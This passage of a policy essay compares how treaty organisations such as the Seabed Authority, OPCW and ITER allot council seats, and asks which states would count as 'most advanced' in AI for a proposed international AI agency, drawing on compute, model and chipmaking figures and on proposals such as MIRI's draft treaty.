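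The Senate kept the United States out of the Authority. Forethought suggests that the cause was the Authority's failure to adopt weighted voting, but this is doubtful because the American government accepted the voting rules in 1994. Many of the senators opposed to the convention disliked any international control of seabed mining, and a better seat on the Authority would not have won them over. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

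### A list that stopped in 1995

The criterion for Group B sets no date for determining which states are the largest investors in seabed mining, but in practice the date has been 1995. That year, eighteen states considered themselves major investors, and they agreed among themselves that the eight largest were China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States.

Before each election the Authority's Secretary-General asks the states on the list for new information, but has little means of making them answer. For the 2026 election the letters went out in November 2025, and three states replied, so the secretariat left the list as it was in 1995. It still includes Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, none of which has an exploration contract or sponsors a company that does. It leaves out Nauru and Tonga, which sponsor contractors.

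By contrast, the secretariat updates the figures for Group A before every election, using published trade and mining statistics. It does not need help from the states competing for seats.

Informal bargains also shape the Council, as they do at the IAEA. France lent its Group B seat to the Netherlands for 2023, and Germany did the same for 2025. The regional groups originally agreed on shares that added up to 37 seats, one more than the Council has, so every region except Eastern Europe gives up a seat in turn. The region giving up a seat can still send a member who can speak but not vote.

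### How three states can stop the Council

The 1994 agreement also protects the groups through its voting rules. If the Council cannot reach consensus, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the members voting, and they fail if a majority in any one "chamber" opposes them. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber of four members, and the developing states in Groups D and E together form a fourth.

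When all 36 members vote, thirteen votes against a proposal are enough to deny it a two-thirds majority. But three of the four members of Group A, B or C can block it through their chamber. In 2026, China, Russia and Japan could have blocked a proposal this way, as could France, Germany and South Korea. The developing states' chamber had twenty members according to the Authority's list, so eleven of them could have blocked one.

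The United States would therefore get a guaranteed place but not a veto. To block a decision through its chamber, it would need two of the other three members of Group A. Its influence would depend heavily on who they were, and the present members include China and Russia.

For mining applications, the agreement reverses the rule. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council approves it unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore secure approval for a plan that the rest of the Council opposes. The same chamber can block regulations its members don't want and prevent the refusal of applications they support.

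The most sensitive questions, such as how to share the benefits of mining, require consensus, so any Council member from any chamber can block a decision.

### Seats for the strongest in each region

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a 41-member Executive Council for the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the ban. Members serve two-year terms, and the treaty reserves no seat for a named state. Each region has a fixed number of seats and normally fills some of them with the states that have the most significant chemical industries.

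| Region | Seats | Of these, for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |

The only indicator is the importance of the national chemical industry, according to "internationally reported and published data". The treaty does not specify whether this means output, sales or the number of factories. It applies the criterion only "as a basis" and requires each region to consider other regional factors. A region can therefore justify leaving out a large producer, and Russia lost its seat in 2023 despite the reserved place. Most of the biggest producers, including the United States, Germany, China, India and Japan, have still sat on the Council almost without a break.

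The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, provides for an Executive Council of 51 and has a more detailed rule. Each of its six regions must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty, as shown by international data. The regions also apply any or all of three further indicators, in whatever order of priority they choose:

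- the number of monitoring stations a state hosts for the treaty's detection network;
- its expertise and experience in monitoring technology;
- its contribution to the organisation's annual budget.

Rounding up a third of each region's seats gives a total of at least 20. One more seat per region goes to the state that has waited longest, and English alphabetical order settles ties. The regions fill the remaining 25 or fewer by rotation or election. Small states have a far better guarantee of a seat than they do at the IAEA, because they will eventually get a turn even if they never win an election.

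The treaty also assigns every state to a region in an annex, so no group can exclude a state like Kazakhstan. Iran objected to Israel's placement in the Middle East and South Asia, but the drafters did not let the objection delay the text.

This rule is untested because the treaty has never entered into force. Its ratification requirement, which also combines names and criteria, has prevented this. The drafters listed in an annex the 44 states that had participated in the 1996 negotiations and appeared in the IAEA's lists of countries with power or research reactors. All 44 must ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The IAEA Statute needed ratification by only three of its five named states to enter into force. Requiring every important state to ratify lets any one of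 them prevent the organisation from being established.

### What a billion dollars buys

The Board of Peace is an international body that Donald Trump set up to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza, though its charter does not mention Gaza and allows a much wider role. Magid's *Full text* reproduces the charter sent with the invitations in January 2026. States can join only if the chairman invites them.

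Under Article 2.2(c), a member serves for at most three years from the day the charter enters into force, unless the chairman renews its membership. This limit does not apply to a state that contributes "more than USD $1,000,000,000 in cash funds" within a year of that day. Aid in kind or a pledge to pay later would not count.

The charter does not make this seat permanent, although news reports often call it that. Article 2.3 lets the chairman remove any member, including one that has paid, unless two thirds of the members overrule him. The organisation also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November, so a state could pay in 2026 and lose its seat when the Board dissolves at the end of 2027.

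The only truly secure position belongs to Donald J. Trump, whom Article 3.2 names as the first chairman, separately from his role as the representative of the United States. He chooses his own successor, and the Board's decisions need his approval. His chairmanship can end only if he resigns or if an executive board that he selects finds unanimously that he is incapable.

Money is an unusually clear criterion because a government can see for itself whether it has paid enough and on time, without experts or an index. It also ensures that a privileged member contributes something, which the IAEA's "most advanced" criterion does not. But it measures willingness to pay, and a rich state with no role in a conflict can meet it more easily than a poor neighbour whose cooperation is essential. The Washington Stand reports that some European governments declined their invitations, so the offer was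 evidently not enough to attract everyone who could afford it.

### Certainty, openness and revision

| Design | Certainty for founders | Openness to newcomers | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Twelve named states keep a permanent say and can block decisions | A research test, but any consultative party can refuse an applicant | All consultative parties must agree and ratify |
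| Seabed Authority | The United States has a guaranteed place if it joins, without a veto of its own | Other states can qualify under current criteria | Consensus in the Council, Assembly approval, then ratification by three quarters of parties |
| OPCW | No state has a guaranteed seat | Every region holds regular elections | No party may vote against, and all that voted in favour must ratify |
| Test-ban treaty | No state has a guaranteed seat | Regional selection, plus a turn for the state that has waited longest | The same as at the OPCW |
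| Board of Peace | The chairman is secure; paying members escape only the term limit | By invitation; the payment option closes after one year | All members and the chairman must approve |

The twelve Antarctic founders have by far the strongest guarantee. All of them, including states with rival territorial claims, are still parties after more than sixty years. The guarantee has helped to keep them together, but so have other features of the treaty, especially Article IV, which set those claims aside without requiring any state to give them up.

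The drawback of the Antarctic system is that its parties find it hard to accept new members. Molenaar (2021), in *Participation in the Antarctic Treaty*, points out that each new participant gains an effective veto, so wider participation may not make the treaty more effective. Existing parties therefore have a reason to be cautious even about an applicant they like. A new member of the OPCW's Council gets only one of 41 votes, and decisions of substance need 28. Other governments risk much less by admitting it, so the test for a seat can be more generous.

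None of the five rules is easy to amend. The American guarantee at the Seabed Authority can change only by amendment, but elsewhere in Group A, new trade figures are enough to make a state eligible. Indonesia has become the second-largest consumer of the minerals, but it still sits in Group E because meeting the threshold only allows a state to compete for one of Group A's four places.

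## Which states would count as most advanced in AI?

Governments could borrow the IAEA's phrase and promise seats in an international AI agency to the members "most advanced" in AI. The phrase could mean the states that host the most computing power, own the most, produce the leading models, make the chips or employ the most researchers. Public figures exist for all of these, and most rank the United States and China highest, but the rank of nearly every other state varies between them.

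Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI chips, data centres and models. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a database of the companies that own them. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) surveys the whole field every year, most recently in the *AI Index Report 2026*. In the table, "compute" means the total computing power of chips designed for AI.

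| Measure | Source and date | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute located in the country | Epoch AI, October 2026, for chips acquired since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| AI compute owned by the country's companies | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Five American companies 71%, all Chinese companies just over 5% |
| Notable AI models released | Stanford HAI, 2025 | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 |
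| Design of AI chips | Stanford HAI, end of 2025 | United States, with Nvidia alone above 60% of total compute; China has a small share through Huawei |
| Manufacture of AI chips | Stanford HAI, 2025 | Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes almost every leading chip |
| AI researchers and developers | Stanford HAI, 2025 | United States in total; Switzerland and Singapore per head |

Talent is the weakest of these measures. The leader depends on whether one counts AI researchers and developers in total or per capita, and they can move between countries. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Counting published papers instead would put China first.

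The count of models has a different weakness, which is that Epoch AI's staff decide which models are "notable", looking at technical advances, historical significance and citations. This takes much the same kind of judgement as deciding which states are "most advanced", and a government that lost a seat could fairly ask why the staff had left out its model.

### The distance to third place

South Korea came third in the number of notable AI models in 2025, with a tenth as many as the United States and a sixth as many as China. If the criterion were the computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable ones, the third state's share would be very small. Poleg calculates in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* that the United States and China account for nearly all of this computing power in Epoch AI's database.

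In compute, the widest gap is between the United States, which ranks first, and China, which ranks second. Since 2022 the United States has acquired about seven times as much compute as China, and all other countries together nearly twice as much as China. The American lead is also growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

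Europe's data centres show how little AI computing power any other single country has. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic.

China looks much closer to the United States if the criterion is the quality of each country's best model. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI.

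Chinese experts also dispute the size of the compute gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimates that the United States has 46 per cent of the world's computing capacity and China 21 per cent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu spoke of computing capacity in general, which may explain part of the difference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share to be 80 per cent by 2028 (IANS, 2026, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*). Each man's forecast favours his own country, but both leave the United States ahead of China. Their disagreement would matter more if votes or budget contributions depended on a state's share.

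A treaty could therefore reserve seats for the two most advanced states without much argument about who they are, but states would disagree about who should get a third.

### Filling the seats

The IAEA's original formula gave seats to the five most advanced members, plus the most advanced member in any area that had none of those five. Applying it to AI requires a ranking that extends well below China, and few sources provide one.

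*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, ranks countries by installed servers. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a study by the company TRG Datacenters based on an Epoch AI dataset, ranks them by the power of their AI clusters (large groups of linked chips). Stanford HAI counts notable models and, separately, data centres of every kind. The table uses the IAEA's eight areas, and a dash means that one of the top five states is already from that area.

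| Seat | Installed servers (MUFG) | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | AI clusters (TRG Datacenters) | Data centres of every kind, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| 2nd | China | China | United Arab Emirates | Germany |
| 3rd | United Kingdom | South Korea | Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom |
| 4th and 5th | Germany, Japan | Two of Canada, France and the United Kingdom | South Korea, France | China, Canada |
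| Middle East and South Asia | India | No country listed | – | India |
| Latin America | No country listed | No country listed | No country listed | Brazil |
| Eastern Europe | No country listed | No country listed | No country listed | Russia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | No country listed | No country listed | No country listed | Australia |
| Africa | No country listed | No country listed | No country listed | No country listed |

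Only the United States has a seat in every column. Ten states appear in at least one column's top five, and third place goes to Britain, South Korea or Saudi Arabia, depending on the column.

The strangest result is in the column for AI clusters, where China ranks seventh worldwide. It doesn't get an area seat either, because South Korea takes the one for the Far East. China ranks this low because the ranking evidently includes unbuilt data centres. TRG Datacenters credits the United States with computing power equal to 39.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but Stanford HAI estimates that the whole world had the equivalent of only 17.1 million at the end of 2025.

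The difference comes from planned sites in Epoch AI's dataset. Of the 23.1 million H100-equivalents credited to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), about 22.5 million match two projects in Abu Dhabi planned for 2029 and 2030. South Korea's entire score of 5.1 million matches one site planned for 2028. The dataset also lists a rumoured Meta campus, marked "unlikely", that would be as large as the biggest Emirati project. China publishes little about its plans, so the US Federal Reserve (2026) left it out of a chart of planned clusters. A criterion that counted plans would therefore reward governments for announcing them.

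Counting all data centres produces a list much closer to the "most advanced" members of the IAEA's first Board in 1957. Eight of the ten states would be the same if South Africa took the African seat, which seems likely, and Russia is counted as the Soviet Union's successor. Germany and China would replace France and Japan. But this is also the worst measure of AI, because it treats a small building full of email servers the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Stanford HAI itself warns that the counts ignore size and computing power. Australia would win a seat with its 314 data centres, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major concentration of AI chips operating there.

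The number of notable models is a more relevant measure, but the counts for countries below South Korea are very small. Canada, France and the United Kingdom released one each in 2025 and would compete for two seats, so a single extra model could decide who gets one. Hong Kong also released one, which a treaty would presumably count as Chinese. Five of the eight areas have no country on the list, so the countries within each may all be tied at zero, as those in one area would have been under Spain's plan for the IAEA Board. The deciding body would have to choose the most advanced country in each of these areas by diplomacy.

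### Which country gets the credit?

A nuclear reactor stays in one country, and each aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. AI has no such register, and companies do most of the development. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the private sector's share of computing power in large AI clusters rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

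Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so several countries can get credit for the same model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford HAI's ranking of organisations puts its research under Google, an American company. Britain and the United States could both reasonably claim DeepMind.

A country's standing in AI can change greatly depending on whether companies are counted where they are based or where they operate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's home nor the location of its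 work proves that the government controls the activity.

The United States leads whether computing power is counted by location or by who owns or uses it. The choice matters a great deal for the UAE, where the Emirati company G42 would build a planned campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with several American companies. A count by location would credit the whole campus to the UAE, while a count by ownership or use might credit much of it to the United States. For China, a count by location would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American export rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes.

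The better measure depends on what the agency does. If it inspects data centres, it needs the consent of the state where they are located, so location is the sensible test. If it regulates how companies train models, the state where a company is headquartered may have more power to enforce the rules. An agency that does both would have good reason to use both measures, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each.

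### What companies and governments conceal

The IAEA's drafters also had to deal with secret weapons programmes in several leading states. But power reactors are large and public, and their output is easy to check, whereas much of the evidence about AI is indirect.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size and training time of several leading models. Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute from the hardware a company used. A count of public releases would also miss any model that a company keeps for its own use.

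Data centres are harder to hide than models, but records of them are still incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, and they round and anonymise the Chinese entries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes a later Epoch AI list of more than sixty giant sites, built or under construction, three of which are in China. These sites account for only about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute, so a state could have a lot of computing power without appearing on the list.

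Smuggling adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China would have to admit that it had these chips for them to count towards a seat.

Even a full and honest count would need a definition of what to count. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. India had a similar dispute with the ILO over who counted as an industrial worker.

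Awarding seats by AI capability could give governments a reason to disclose more, because hidden capability would not count toward a seat. But the figures they report might also decide which sites the agency inspects or limits. A state sure of its seat would then want to report as little as possible, and a state just below the threshold would want to exaggerate. The agency would therefore need its own figures, which are hard to get if it can collect them only after its members have agreed on who governs it.

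### How long would a ranking last?

In AI, unlike nuclear power, two years might be enough to make a list obsolete.

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a state that had 10 per cent of the total and added nothing would have 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two. Growth may now be a little slower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at this rate, the state's share would still fall to 1.6 per cent after two years.

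Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put China's share of computing power at about 20 per cent at the start of 2019, 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and 15 per cent in March 2025. They were unsure whether the 2022 peak was real or the result of missing data. China would have ranked second either way, but a smaller state with an equally uncertain share could gain or lose a seat because of gaps in the data.

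Model counts are just as unstable. According to Fudan University, China released 15 notable models in both 2023 and 2024, while the American total fell from 61 to 40. China's total doubled in 2025. In the earlier editions of Stanford's index, France came third, with eight models in 2023 and three in 2024, when South Korea had one. A council elected on the 2024 figures for a three-year term would have seated France as the third most advanced state, but a year later France would have been level with Canada and Britain.

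The next large data centres could also go to different countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model how profitable it is to build them in various places and find that speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes. The United States and the UAE rank highest. But if American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, and if India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. This ranking shows where investors might want to build rather than capability, but it is a fair guide to how easily the lower places could change.

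The South Korean site planned for 2028 could cost as much as 35 billion dollars, and no sensible government would spend that just to gain one vote among thirty or forty on the council. A government that already had such plans might speed them up, however, or offer foreign companies tax breaks to build on its territory, as Liberia once attracted foreign ships. Data centres are much harder to attract than ship registrations. In the model, most of the cost is computing equipment, which has a similar price everywhere, so only very large subsidies make much difference.

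This incentive would work against an agency meant to slow or limit the growth of compute, because its members would gain standing by building more of it. The research test in Antarctica similarly encouraged governments to build stations on scarce ice-free land.

A compute criterion would also give the United States some influence over who qualified. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the US government decides which countries may buy the best of them. Huawei is the main alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States had similar influence over nuclear power in the 1950s as a supplier of reactors and enriched uranium, but other suppliers later emerged. China would have good reason to object to a rule under which American export licences could determine who gets a seat.

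### Seats for the makers of chips

Chipmaking changes more slowly than the other measures. Stanford HAI notes that every layer of the chip industry takes decades of accumulated expertise to enter. This makes it the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology, and it brings in states that have little compute of their own:

- **Taiwan** is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.
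- **South Korea** has SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. The third, Micron, is American.
- **The Netherlands** has ASML, which *Global AI Analysis* describes as having a monopoly on the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
- **Japan** supplies materials and has several leading equipment makers, including Tokyo Electron.

Belgium defended the uranium producers' seats at the IAEA by arguing that there could be no agency without them. The chipmaking states could make the same argument with more justification. Uranium came from many countries, including some that the Statute did not name, whereas nobody can replace ASML or TSMC within a few years. An agency limiting or tracking AI compute would find it much easier to count chips at a few factories than to search for them in thousands of data centres. Epoch AI already relies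 on this for its national estimates, which it says are possible because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a finished piece of silicon into a usable component.

This argument shows that the agency needs these states' membership and export records. It doesn't quite show that they should help govern the agency, since a treaty could require them to report without giving them a seat. But governments rarely accept burdensome duties without getting something in return, and these four would lose more from limits on chip sales than almost anyone else. Giving them seats is a fairly small concession to make for their cooperation.

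Supplier seats would be hard to limit, because the supply chain that Liu and Turobov describe has fourteen layers. China could claim a supplier's seat as well, because it has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chip manufacturing requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). If every necessary input earned a seat, the council would soon be as large as the plenary. A defensible limit would be to count only inputs that other states could not replace within, say, five years, but someone would have to judge which inputs met that test.

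Trade figures alone would not settle which states are most advanced in AI. The Netherlands and Japan are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. In 2025 China also imported $3.4 billion worth of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and only about $2 billion directly from the United States. An analyst quoted by index.vn attributes the rise in shipments from Malaysia and Singapore largely to American manufacturers that have expanded there. A ranking by shipments would put Malaysia above the United States, even though American companies make many of the machines.

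A supplier's seat would make the most difference to the Netherlands, which is not among the top five in any of the four rankings above. Japan and South Korea each qualify under at least one of them. Treaty drafters would do better to describe the supplier's role than to name the states, because a state's name can stay in a treaty after the reason for including it has gone, as Belgium's did in the IAEA Statute. Even Taiwan's position could weaken, since TSMC has already begun production in the United States.

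### Taiwan

Taiwan would rank first in chip manufacture, but it could not hold a seat in an agency open only to UN members. It has had no representation at the UN since 1971. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China, which claims it as a province, opposes its participation in organisations whose members are states.

The IAEA has partly solved this problem. Taiwan lost its place there in December 1971 as well, but IAEA inspectors have continued to check its nuclear facilities under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. An AI agency could inspect Taiwan's chip factories in the same way. Taiwan would then have to follow rules it had no vote on, possibly including rules on exporting chips, its most valuable product. It might agree in return for American support, on which its security already depends, but the agency's access would then depend on relations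 between Washington and Taipei.

Other organisations have found wording that lets Taiwan join. The World Trade Organization admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own trade policy, and Taiwan became a member in January 2002, three weeks after China. Several fisheries commissions let it take part in decisions as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. Every member of these bodies can take part in the main decisions, so nobody had to agree that Taiwan outranked other members. A seat reserved for the most advanced states would imply such a ranking, which would be harder for Beijing to accept.

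China would also have to approve the wording, because an AI agency without China would be of limited use. Taiwan's recent experience is discouraging. It attended the ICAO Assembly as a guest in 2013 but has not been invited since.

Even if Taiwan were left out, China might ask the deciding body to count Taiwan's factories as Chinese, which would make China the world's leading chipmaker. The United States would refuse to accept this. Counting production by customs territory, as trade statistics already do, would avoid the question of sovereignty.

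### The European Union

All 27 members of the European Union (EU) could join an AI agency, but the EU itself is not a state.

Treating the EU as a single state would help it on some measures. The five EU countries in Stanford HAI's list of the fifteen with the most data centres have 1,461 between them, more than three times China's 449. Combining the countries helps less on measures closer to AI. The EU has under 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to MUFG, and Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 attributes only one notable model to an EU country, France. Even so, the EU might well come third on compute, a position no member could hold securely alone.

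The EU's better claim is legal, because its AI Act applies in all 27 member countries and the European Commission, its executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If an international agency set standards for such models, the Commission would have to carry out many of them, and neither France nor Germany could promise this on its own. But national governments remain responsible for defence and national security, so the EU could not speak for its members on everything an AI agency might do.

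The EU has been a member of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) since 1991. On subjects that the EU controls, it can cast one vote for each of its member states in the meeting, and those states then cannot vote themselves, which prevents double counting in the plenary. But the FAO's constitution bars the EU from election to bodies with restricted membership, such as the FAO Council, so the FAO offers no model for giving the EU a seat on a governing body.

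An AI treaty could go further and give the EU one seat in place of its members' seats. Smaller EU countries would gain from this, since few of them could ever qualify alone. France and Germany would each give up the chance of a seat, and neither has shown any wish to do so at the UN, where Germany is still asking for its own permanent seat. Giving the EU a seat in addition to its members' seats would revive the old IAEA complaint that Western Europe had too many seats, and the region has less AI compute than a single US state.

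## Who would hold the seats in the AI bodies proposed or founded so far?

People who design AI bodies have mostly avoided ranking states by how advanced they are. The most detailed proposal for an international limit on AI names the United States and China. The organisation China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 appears to give every member a seat on its council. Many other proposals compare a future agency to an existing organisation without specifying who would sit on the new agency's board.

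### What "an IAEA for AI" leaves open

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed giving this authority the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but didn't mention a governing body. According to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported a global agency, while British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

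Taken literally, these comparisons imply different boards. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for the "most advanced" members. At CERN, every member state has a seat and one vote on the Council, however much it pays. But people who call for an IAEA for AI usually mean an agency with inspectors, and inspectors could work for almost any kind of board.

Nabil opposes a single AI agency because governments disagree about which dangers of AI matter most, whereas they broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful. In 2023, India and Russia opposed even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. This disagreement also affects the choice of seats, because a rule that gives seats to advanced states has to specify what they must be advanced in. A board for autonomous weapons could hardly leave out Israel and Turkey, but a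 board that supervised the training of large models would have much less reason to include them.

Companies are another difficulty, since they build nearly all the leading models. Nabil discusses a 2023 classification of AI institutions into four types, one of which is a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies. The vaccine alliance Gavi is an existing partnership of this kind. Its board has had named seats for the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, plus one seat each for vaccine makers in rich and in developing countries. Naming AI companies would be riskier than naming states. A 2020 list of the leading companies would have left out Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

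ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation and leaves individual airlines to those governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, uses this as the model for an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. If its council were elected as ICAO's is, losing a seat could hurt a country more than losing its ICAO seat hurt Russia, because the council's standards would determine whom a country could trade with.

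*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes much further. It proposes that one international body be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members banning all other such work. Seats would matter a great deal, because a government that lost a vote would have no project of its own to turn to.

### Votes in proportion to contributions

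A body can also give every member a seat but unequal votes. Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies, because most of the opposition to it has come from developing countries. It notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender China helped found, with only about 3 and 1 per cent of the votes.

The bank is fairly weak evidence, because a small shareholder in a bank risks a limited sum of money, while a small shareholder in an AI project might risk its security. Forethought acknowledges states may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in a lot of money. Members of a joint project to build AI would probably have to pay in that much. Members of an agency that inspected data centres might not, since inspecting data centres costs far less than building them.

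Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is the usual model for such a project. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, a member's share of the votes rose or fell with its use of the satellites, so members did not have to amend the treaty when other countries began to catch up with the United States. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, from at least four members of the board.

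If an AI body used Intelsat's rules and allotted votes by the location of AI compute, the United States would have about 72 per cent of the votes and could reach a two-thirds majority alone. A cap of 40 per cent would prevent that, but the United States could still block any important decision. China, with about 10 per cent of the compute, could not block one without a large group of allies. Such a body could therefore suit a project among the United States and its partners, but China would have little reason to join.

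ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in France, is a better precedent for including both. Its seven members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the EU has about 45 per cent and each of the others roughly 10 per cent, according to Forethought. But the budget, the choice of Director-General, new members and amendments all require unanimity, so every member has a veto on the most important questions, whatever its share of the votes.

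ITER also gives the EU a seat, which the FAO Council does not. Russia is still a member despite invading Ukraine in 2022. This is encouraging, but ITER's members are building a machine together and do not have to inspect one another's secret facilities.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty appears in a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, mainly by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

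- above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, it would need approval and monitoring;
- below 10²² operations, it would be free of both.

Anyone with more than sixteen H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and any Council member could veto that body's decisions. As many other countries as possible would join the agreement, but they would not automatically sit on the Council.

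The Council could admit more states. Scher and colleagues expect the candidates to be countries with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they do not make this a criterion that entitles a country to a seat.

The consensus rule makes no practical difference while the Council has two members, because a majority of two is also two. It would matter once a third state joined, because that state would also have a veto. The two founders would then have the same reason to be cautious about newcomers as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty.

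The most likely candidates are Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have leverage through chipmaking. All three are American allies, which would add to the difficulty. They could not outvote China, which would keep its veto, but China would need their consent for every decision it wanted. It might well ask for a seat for a friendly state in return, as members of the League of Nations did when Germany wanted a permanent seat.

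### Does speed require so few seats?

Scher and colleagues' main argument for the small Council is that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve a change. This argument is stronger for AI than for most fields because, according to their paper, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years (10²⁴ / 3²). In a little over four years it would take less than 10²², few enough that anyone could train it without approval.

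The restrictions on research should slow this down but might not stop it. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress. The Council might therefore have to lower the limits quickly. An amendment procedure like the IAEA's would be too slow, since the enlargement approved in 1999 has still not taken effect.

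However, a treaty can change its limits quickly without confining the decision to two states. Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but its adjustment procedure lets the parties quickly tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The new limits normally bind every party six months after formal notice, without ratification.

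That procedure would be harder to use for AI. Ozone negotiators usually knew in advance which chemicals they would discuss, whereas a discovery in AI might require a decision within weeks, based on intelligence that neither superpower wanted to share with 190 governments. A small body would have an advantage in such an emergency, which supports creating a small emergency committee but doesn't explain why the same two states should also control permanent changes to the rules.

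### Should two states decide for the rest?

The more persuasive reason for naming the United States and China is that no limit on frontier AI could work without them. Most leading developers are in the two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

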